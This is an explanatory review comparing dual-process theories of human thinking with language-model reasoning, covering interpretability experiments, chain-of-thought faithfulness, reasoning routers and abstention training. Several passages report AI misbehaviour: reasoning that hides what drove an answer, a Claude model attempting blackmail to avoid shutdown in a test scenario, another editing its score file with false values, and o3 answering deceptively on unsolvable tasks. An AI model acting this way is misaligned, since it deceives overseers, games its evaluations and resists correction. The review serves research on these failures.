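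To measure gender bias, they simulated activity spreading through each network from words such as "woman" and "man". If more activity reached "nurse" from "woman" than from "man", the network contained the stereotype that nurses are women. In the human networks, bias was consistently stronger for associations than for definitions and categories. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, did not show this pattern consistently.

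The paper concludes that structured knowledge helps to regulate bias in people but not in these models. However, the human associations came from thousands of ordinary people, and the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database, whereas the models generated all three themselves. The lower bias in the human definitions may therefore reflect careful editing rather than how people deliberate. The human category network also linked both "nurse" and "doctor" more closely to men, so its lower score for female stereotypes does not mean that it was neutral. Most importantly for the analogy, the experiment did not compare direct answers with reasoned ones, so it does not show whether a model can correct for biased associations in a chain of thought.

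### The same error from different causes

People and models may make the same mistake for different reasons. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models: a Review* (not the similarly titled paper by Hagendorff and colleagues) concludes that it is still unclear how far models' biases come from human-like processes. They could instead be mainly a by-product of training on human-written text. A model might answer 10 cents because it has learned a general shortcut, or because many people wrote that answer to similar problems.

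Tempting errors outnumbered correct answers both in GPT-3-davinci-003's direct answers and in people's. But any process that subtracts one price from the other will produce that pattern on the usual bat-and-ball problems. Researchers can tell such processes apart only by changing the problem in a way that affects one but not another.

Frederick's banana-and-bagel problem has the same structure as the bat-and-ball problem, but its total of 37 cents has no convenient split, and people do much better on it. A model that has learned to subtract whenever it reads "more than" should still subtract 13 cents and answer 24, just as readily as it answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem. Hagendorff and colleagues used totals such as $1.40 and $54, which split as conveniently as $1.10, so their results can't show whether the models' errors come from the convenient split or from a learned habit of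 subtracting. Testing a model on both kinds of total, with and without written steps, would show whether its errors depend on the same feature of the problem as people's do.

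## Evidence from inside the models: hidden steps and unfaithful explanations

Researchers can examine and change the numbers inside a language model, as well as compare its answers with people's. In the analogy, a forward pass makes associations and a chain of thought reasons. The analogy is wrong about the forward pass if a single pass carries out several steps of inference, and wrong about the chain of thought if the written steps do not produce the answer.

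### Tracing and changing a forward pass

At each token position, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. A single number in that list rarely corresponds to anything recognisable, because models represent more concepts than they have units. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network to re-express the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, as "features" (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). The network had 30 million features, few of them active at once, and many matched a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers could then trace which features increased the activity of others as the model produced an answer.

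A diagram made this way is only a hypothesis, because the substitute network copies the original imperfectly. To test a diagram, the researchers suppressed or added the activity of particular features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted. They found the diagrams satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published successful cases. Their results therefore show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

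### Two steps before the first word

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. It could have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or first worked out that the state was Texas. The diagram contained both routes. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then replaced the Texas activity with California activity taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento, which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced.

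Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested hidden steps on a larger scale in newer Claude models. Their method finds the pattern of activity that makes a model more likely to produce a given token, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the list of numbers at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer. J_ℓ therefore records how small changes at layer ℓ affect the end of the computation. The average covers a thousand passages, which reduces the influence of any particular context. Applying J_ℓ to the activity at a layer, and then the model's usual conversion from numbers to tokens, gives a ranked list of words that this activity tends to lead to.

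One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns in the model's activity, left everything else alone, and let the pass continue. For example, if the activity had contained 4 units of the spider pattern and 1 of the ant pattern, they would have changed these to 1 and 4. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6 after the swap.

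Exchanging the animals took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17 percent of the model's layers. If the spider pattern had worked only because it contained a little of the pattern for "8", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a related explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital, without first identifying France. Nanda thinks the results from Claude make this unlikely. He also replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, but on some prompts exchanging the answer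 worked about as well as exchanging the intermediate step, which weakens the case for two separate steps on those prompts.

A model can also do longer calculations within a pass. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing any steps. In its middle and later layers, 21 reached the top of the ranking first, then 42, then 49.

### Planning a rhyme

When writing rhyming poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes planned a rhyme before starting a line, rather than looking for one only at the end. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written any of the next line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed earlier words in that line, so the planned ending influenced how the line led up to it.

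Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The other poems may have involved no planning, or the substitute network may have failed to capture it. The table compares this experiment with the others.

| Hidden content | Replacement | Effect on the output | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | California | Austin becomes Sacramento | One detailed example |
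| Spider, and similar unstated links | Ant, and similar alternatives | 8 becomes 6 | 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5; 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| France, and other countries, months, animals and numbers | China, and similar alternatives | The capital, language and continent change to match | 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger exchange |
| A planned rhyme | "Rabbit" or "green" | The line ends with the inserted word | 70% of cases in a sample of 25 poems |

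The failures are hard to interpret because a replacement may not match how the model represents a concept. But the successes rule out a simple version of the analogy in which a forward pass only produces a familiar response to the input text.

Two separate associations could explain how the model gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but the exchange of France for China is harder to explain this way. The researchers made the same change whether the prompt asked for a capital, a language or a continent, and the model answered for China each time. An associative account would have to explain how the question selects the right association. Ruling out association still would not make the process Type 2, since people can also make fast inferences without deliberating. Evans and Stanovich's definition depends more on whether the forward pass uses anything like working memory.

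### Something like working memory within a pass

Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings with global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, while a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. A person can report that information, hold it in mind and reason with it. The researchers looked for patterns that a model could put into words, and found that these patterns also had several of the workspace's other functions. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

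In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through writing the word "crookedly", "nine" ranked high in its middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although it wrote only the sentence. The model could therefore hold and use intermediate results that it did not write down.

Other tasks did not depend on these patterns. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

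A similar experiment used the length of a line of text. The model could break lines at about the right place without any number ranking high. When asked how many characters a line had, it answered 46, and number words appeared in the ranking. When asked only for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and number words appeared more often. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed that answer to "S" but did not change where the model broke lines.

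The researchers also removed the ten strongest word-related patterns at each position, across a range of layers. The most extensive removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but left tasks such as judging a text's sentiment nearly unchanged. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This is good evidence that written steps can do work that the layers would otherwise have to do.

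Another experiment resembles an override. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and then had to name either the implied country or a different one. According to Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, removing the France pattern from the earlier workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France. But it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when told to avoid it. Suppressing the obvious answer evidently depended on representing it first. Stanovich assigns this kind of inhibition to the algorithmic mind, though the instructions called for it here, as they do in many experiments on people.

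These findings suggest that something in the layers performs some of the functions of working memory, which Type 1 processing does not need. If language models have two types of processing, the boundary between them may therefore lie within the forward pass rather than between a direct answer and a chain of thought.

This store also seems to have limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read ranked high at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. It also had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept in mind. But unlike a person, the model can retrieve what it computed at any earlier position in the text.

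In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations have a privileged role in reasoning and report, but they are less sure that these form a single workspace. The method selects patterns by their influence on later words, so it may group patterns that have little else in common. It also mostly misses concepts that have no single-token name. The division into flexible and automatic tasks is less secure too, because Gurnee and colleagues count a task as automatic if it does not need the patterns. To predict which tasks will need them, they would need another definition of automaticity.

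### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

If a model can reason within a single forward pass, it may settle on an answer before it writes any steps. The written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Reading a chain of thought cannot establish whether it is faithful, so researchers test it by changing something and observing the effect.

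Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask each question with and without a suggestion such as "a professor thinks the answer is C", then look at the cases in which the model switched to C. In an invented example, if the model switched on 40 questions and its reasoning mentioned the hint on 10 of them, its faithfulness on this test would be 25 percent, before correcting for switches that would have happened by chance.

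Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested cues of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the correct option in every example question was (A). The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers checked that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the cue.

Another method is to shorten the chain of thought or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the altered steps. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) found large differences between tasks. A chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems.

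Both studies used models without special training in reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) repeated the hint test with reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39 percent of the time. The chains of thought that left it out were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made the chains more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off well short of full disclosure.

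These percentages measure only how often a model disclosed one influence. A chain of thought can leave out an influence and still be necessary for reaching the answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments in favour of C, and that biased, incomplete reasoning might then determine its answer.

Internal evidence can sometimes distinguish these cases. Lindsey and colleagues describe a problem in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply a cosine by five. It could not easily calculate the cosine, and the user had suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4, but its internal activity showed that it had obtained 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer.

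A common reply is that the hints in such tests are simple enough for a model to use without writing anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that chains become much more informative when the model needs them. If using a hint requires a complicated calculation, the model has to write that calculation out. The two-step questions and school mathematics problems fit this reply, since the layers can handle a short inference on their own but written steps help with a longer one. Chen and colleagues found less faithful chains on harder questions, but this does not necessarily contradict the reply, because a hint can make even a very hard question easy enough to answer without those steps.

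The reply is convincing about the steps themselves. If a model cannot reach an answer without intermediate results, and those results are in the text, the model must be doing some of its computation through the text. But the text may still omit some of what influenced the model's choice of steps.

Gurnee and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, changing the model's internal activity and observing its written reasoning. In a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. In 71 percent of runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that figure fell to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. Part of the fall was predictable, because these patterns lead the model to write such words. The rise in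 blackmail attempts is more informative, because it suggests that the written remarks corresponded to something that affected the model's decision.

The same method also found content inside the model that its chain of thought left out. When asked to improve a system's performance, Claude Opus 4.6 edited the file that recorded its score. As it wrote the false values, "manipulation" ranked high internally, although nothing in the nearby text suggested it. Examples like this don't establish how often chains of thought are unfaithful.

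### People also explain after the fact

People also give reasons that did not produce their choices. In experiments on choice blindness, which Dehaene and Naccache cite, participants look at photographs of two faces and choose the one they find more attractive. The experimenter then secretly hands them the other photograph, and many explain why they preferred the face they had rejected.

When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But internally, one path had estimated that the sum was near 92, while another had worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a separate way. Similarly, someone who knows a sum by heart might explain it with the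 method they learned at school.

People and models are sometimes right about themselves. Dehaene and Naccache say that human introspection is genuine but largely limited to slow, serial thinking, and the experiments on Claude suggest a similar limit. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, swapping the word-related pattern for another usually changed its report to match. In representations of whole concepts, swapping the part made up of these patterns brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the much larger remainder. The model's reports therefore depended on the same small set of patterns that it used for flexible reasoning, and it may not have been able to report the method it used for addition.

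Unfaithful explanations are therefore a weak reason to deny that models resemble people, but this similarity supports the System 1 / System 2 analogy less than it may seem to. The people in the photograph experiment explained a choice after making it, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer, and the analogy likens it to the thinking itself. If the model's answer is already fixed before the chain begins, the chain resembles justification. That is one function of human deliberation, but the chain does not correct an intuition or work out a new answer.

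It is also hard to say whether people or models explain their reasoning more faithfully. Researchers cannot make a person forget a question before asking it again with a hint, or delete one of the person's thoughts and rerun the rest, so no human figure is directly comparable to the models' 25 and 39 percent.

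## Deployed systems: what decides when and how a model deliberates

In a deployed AI system, different parties can do the jobs that Stanovich gives to the reflective mind: starting deliberation, regulating it (by doubting, checking and stopping), and holding the goals and standards of evidence that it serves. A user might start the reasoning, the model's weights might regulate it, and the developer might have set the standards during training.

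### What starts the reasoning

In the simplest arrangement, a person decides whether the model deliberates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid model that Anthropic released in 2025, could answer directly or reason first, depending on a setting. Turning on such a setting is like an experimenter instructing people to reason logically. Because the person starts the deliberation, the model does not have to detect that a question is hard.

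When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it used a separate program to decide when the system should deliberate. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a "router" that picks between them based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the request, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on records of when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and how often the answers were correct.

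Of these designs, the router looks most like a separate level of control and resembles the switching component Booch and colleagues had proposed. But it picked a model before that model began work, so it could not respond to a conflict that appeared partway through a problem.

Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, and Fortune (2025) reported that many blamed the router for poor performance. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and Go plans to reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. After that, whether a question triggered reasoning could depend on the user's subscription as well as the question.

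Developers who build on OpenAI's models choose an effort level, which can range from "none" to "max". OpenAI says that its models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks within the same level. Developers can turn reasoning off by choosing "none" on some models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, but some recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, do not accept that setting.

Anthropic now leaves more of the decision about when and how much to reason to the model. It deprecated the token budgets that developers used to set for reasoning and replaced them with effort levels. According to its documentation page *Steering thinking*, a model may answer a simple factual question directly and then reason about a harder one in the same conversation. No effort level guarantees reasoning on every request, although Anthropic said in an earlier version of the page that Claude "always thinks" at the highest level.

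The effort level also becomes part of the text the model reads, so it is closer to an instruction than a mechanical control. Developers can get a similar effect by adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message. Such instructions do not always work. For example, asking Claude Haiku 5.5 to answer without deliberating does not reliably reduce its reasoning.

| Arrangement | Example | What controls whether reasoning starts |
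|---|---|---|
| On/off setting | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The user or developer |
| Router | GPT-5 in ChatGPT at its launch | A separate trained program, which users can influence |
| Effort level | GPT-6.2 Astra | The developer sets a level, and the model's weights adjust the amount |
| Adaptive reasoning | Claude Opus 5.5 | The model's weights, influenced by the effort level and the prompt |

Adaptive reasoning complicates experiments that compare a model with and without reasoning. A "high reasoning" condition may include answers for which the model wrote no reasoning, probably on the easier questions. Anthropic's software returns reasoning in a separate block, so researchers can identify these answers.

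It also offers a way to avoid the regress that Woods found in Stanovich's model, in which something must start the process that starts deliberation. Anthropic does not explain the mechanism, but the simplest one would be for a forward pass to assign a probability to the token that opens a block of reasoning, as it does to any other token. Starting to deliberate would then be as automatic as giving a direct answer, as De Neys proposes it is for people.

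### Why reward can teach a model to reason

Developers can train a model to reason by rewarding correct answers, without rewarding the reasoning itself. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) analyses when this should work for model-free learning, which relies on past rewards instead of predicted consequences.

The thought MDP extends the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard description of an agent that repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and may receive a reward. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards worth less, so a reward of 1 after *k* steps is worth γᵏ. The thought MDP adds thought actions, which change the agent's internal thought state but earn no reward and leave the outside world unchanged. For a language model, the thought state is the ungraded text, and the ordinary actions are the tokens of the final answer.

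Their first result is that the best possible policy, or rule for choosing actions, never thinks. An agent that thinks for *k* steps before acting gets only γᵏ times the value of doing the same thing immediately. But an agent that has not yet learned the best policy may do better by thinking.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a row of ten positions and a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two thought states. At first, it always moves left in one and always moves right in the other. Suppose that it is in the "left" state, four moves from the reward, and that γ is 0.9. If we apply the discount once for every step, its options have these values:

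| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Move right once, then follow the old habit of moving left | 0 |
| Change thought state, then move right four times | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 |
| Move right four times without thinking | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 |

The learning procedure evaluates a change to one action assuming the agent will otherwise behave as before. At the start, it therefore compares only the first two plans, and the agent learns to think. Over later rounds, the agent learns to move right in both thought states. By the tenth round in Hanna and Corrado's example, it no longer thinks.

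More generally, let *v* be the expected value of the agent's existing behaviour, *s* the outside situation, and τ′ the thought state that a thought would produce. The procedure selects that thought only if γ*v*(*s*, τ′) is greater than the value of every ordinary action available now. The agent must therefore already behave better in the new thought state. On this account, reinforcement learning teaches the model to write text that brings out abilities it acquired in pretraining, rather than creating the ability to reason from nothing.

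Useful thoughts also have to occur often enough for training to find them. Suppose a model succeeds 1 percent of the time when it answers directly and 30 percent when it reasons, but reasons on only a tenth of its attempts. It then both reasons and succeeds on 3 percent of attempts (0.1 × 0.3). Because this exceeds 1 percent, thinking lowers an upper bound on how hard the task is to learn, under the paper's assumptions. If the model reasoned on only 2 percent of attempts, the product would be 0.6 percent and this result would no longer apply.

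To see whether language models meet the basic condition, Hanna and Corrado asked 11 openly available models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without written partial sums. All 11 did better with the partial sums. Accuracy rose from 5 to 96 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, for example, and from 0 to 49 percent in Llama-2-7B. But Hanna and Corrado supplied the partial sums, so each model only had to do the last addition. The experiment shows that good intermediate text helps, but it didn't measure how often a model would write such text unprompted.

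Hanna and Corrado note that DeepSeek rewarded R1 for enclosing its reasoning in the proper markers as well as for correct answers. R1 is therefore not a clear example of a model that learned to start reasoning only because reasoning led to correct answers.

The theory seems to predict that models will eventually stop reasoning, as the agent in the row of positions did, provided they can learn the best immediate action for every situation. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot do this for long serial problems, so writing out steps should remain useful. Hanna and Corrado leave open the effect of limited capacity. In their small experiment with a simulated grid, thinking fell from about 30 percent of the agent's actions to about 15 percent, then levelled off.

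### When to stop

In a thought MDP, thinking ends when another step would not raise the expected reward enough to make up for the delay. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a step would raise the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.54, the agent should stop, because 0.9 × 0.54 is 0.486, which is less than 0.50. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change this comparison, so discounting alone gives an agent no reason to think longer about a high-stakes decision, such as a mortgage, than about a puzzle.

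If each step carried a fixed penalty, the amount at stake would affect whether another step was worthwhile. Ignoring the discount, a penalty of 0.05 makes a gain of 0.04 too small to pursue but a gain of 0.40 worthwhile. The developer chooses the discount and any penalty, and so helps determine how persistent the trained model will be.

OpenAI says in its system card that reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, but it doesn't support this with an experiment that isolates the ability. Recognising a mistake is also different from recognising a finished solution. In experiments by Shojaee and colleagues, models kept working on easy puzzles they had already solved.

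Developers can also cut off a model's reasoning by capping the total number of tokens it generates. OpenAI warns that a model may reach the cap before it produces any visible answer. People who run out of time, by contrast, can usually still give their first intuition.

### Learning to admit defeat

OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks that were unsolvable or lacked necessary information, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The training included programming tasks with insurmountable obstacles, broken web-browsing tools, and questions about missing images. The system card compares the result with o3, an earlier reasoning model.

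| Test | o3 | GPT-5's reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses to programming tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable or unclear questions on which the model rightly held back | 44% | 53% |

The last row comes from AbstentionBench, an outside collection of questions that a model should decline to answer. The model improved much less there than on the tests that resembled its training. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but it suggests that the model learned to express doubt in particular situations more than it learned to do so in general.

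Rewarding only correct answers can discourage doubt. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance earn nothing, guessing is always at least as good as declining. Suppose that a wrong answer instead costs *c* points. A model that is right with probability *p* should answer only if

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50 percent, and a penalty of 3 points sets it at 75 percent. The developer in effect sets the standard of evidence by choosing the penalty. OpenAI acknowledges that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

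The goals of the reasoning also come partly from outside the model. Users set the immediate task, while developers decide what to reward in training. GPT-5's router learned from users' preferences as well as from correctness, and users may prefer a quick or agreeable answer to a careful one. A model can apply these goals and standards without being able to ask, as Stanovich's smoker does, whether a goal is worth having.

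### Self-assessment before and after answering

If a model can estimate its chance of success, that estimate could help determine when it checks its work or declines to answer. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks, from programming to understanding other people's emotions. After answering, each model rated its confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10.

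The researchers measured how well each rating separated wrong answers from right ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a worse rating than a randomly chosen right one, so 50 percent is chance. For most models, ratings of effort or ability worked better than confidence. On the harder tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 6.7 percentage points for commercial models and 8.9 points for open ones. Ratings of effort were also less optimistic.

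These ratings come too late to affect the answers they describe, so in a further experiment the researchers let models decline hard questions, sometimes after considering how much effort each question would take. They scored the models' choices with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of its potential errors that it avoided by declining.

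| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | F1 when it could decline | F1 when it considered effort first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 27.7% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A high F1 score can partly reflect a readiness to decline. Claude could have scored about 0.84 by declining every question, because it got almost 72 percent of them wrong when it had to answer. But its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 28.2 to 39.4 percent when it considered effort first, so it was not declining at random.

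Considering effort and ability made the ratings from Gemini and the open models more informative, but these models still rarely declined the questions they should have. In Stanovich's terms, this resembles a person who senses that an answer is doubtful and gives it anyway. A model's monitoring and control can therefore differ in quality, and improving one may not improve the other.

It is less clear whether the ratings reflect introspection. A model might rate a question as difficult because similar questions in its training were difficult, without detecting anything about its own processing. This explanation seems incomplete, because larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and the ratings remained useful after the researchers controlled for text length and an outside estimate of difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave the question open.

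### A missing level or a learned behaviour

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that AI systems especially lack metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. Bengio, who set out the agenda for System 2 deep learning, is a co-author. Johnson and colleagues distinguish strategies for solving a problem from strategies for choosing among them. For example, a leading cardiologist may know both "trust your judgement" and "trust the expert", but she needs metacognition to recognise that a junior colleague knows more about a particular patient.

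Johnson and colleagues describe metacognition as seeking missing information, resolving conflicts between strategies, and checking whether the outcome makes sense, which covers much of what Stanovich assigns to the reflective mind. They doubt that learning from experience will be enough to produce it, because training usually rewards the output and not the reasoning behind it. A model trained this way can give an acceptable answer for the wrong reasons.

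They suggest training a model first to choose a suitable strategy and then to carry it out. They also propose new components, such as a checkpoint that makes the model reconsider when its confidence falls below a threshold, a controller that selects among specialised modules, and an "auditor" that checks for inconsistencies. Bellini-Leite (2024), in *Dual Process Theory for Large Language Models*, describes chain of thought and related methods as imitations of Type 2 reasoning. He suggests that psychological research on executive functions, thinking dispositions and creativity could help reduce false or invented answers.

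The thought-MDP analysis supports a rival view, that control is another behaviour a model learns. The same policy chooses thoughts and answers, so no separate controller is necessary. Developers have moved in this direction too. OpenAI planned from the start to merge GPT-5's two models into one, and Anthropic's models now vary their own reasoning. Both moves could have commercial reasons, so they are weak evidence that a separate controller would work less well.

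The two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of problem. Rewarding correct answers can teach a model when reasoning helps in arithmetic or programming. Johnson and colleagues focus mainly on problems with conflicting values or unpredictable outcomes, which may have no correct answer to reward. They also concede that current models have rudimentary metacognition. The evidence on models declining questions supports their concern about control, but it does not show that the remedy must be a new component. Rewarding a model for acting on its own assessments might also work.

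### Comparing one model with another

Stanovich's case for a reflective mind relies partly on differences in judgment between people of similar intelligence. Language models with similar factual knowledge can likewise differ in how well they withhold answers that would be wrong. The GPT-5 system card reports how two small reasoning models did, without web access, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24 percent and wrong on 75 percent. Its successor was right on 22 percent but wrong on only 26 percent, which implies that it gave no answer to about half of the questions.

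Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a similar separation. Gemini was the most accurate of the six models when they had to answer, but the worst at declining when given the choice. Neither comparison covers all of rational judgement, which also includes weighing evidence fairly and resisting the framing of a question. Neither was designed to test whether capability and judgement are separate factors across models.

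Even a study that did so would reveal little about the structure of any one model. Models are not independent of one another. For example, four of the 12 that Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen 3 family, and models in a family usually share much of their training. Capability and judgement might rise together because wealthy developers invest in both, or diverge because one developer penalises wrong answers more heavily. Two models could also have the same mechanism but different thresholds for declining. As with people, comparing models would not detect a controller that they all shared.

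A more direct test would be to remove a particular pattern of activity inside a single model. If the model then no longer checked its work unprompted but could still check it when told to, that would be evidence that starting a check depends on something separate from the ability to carry it out.
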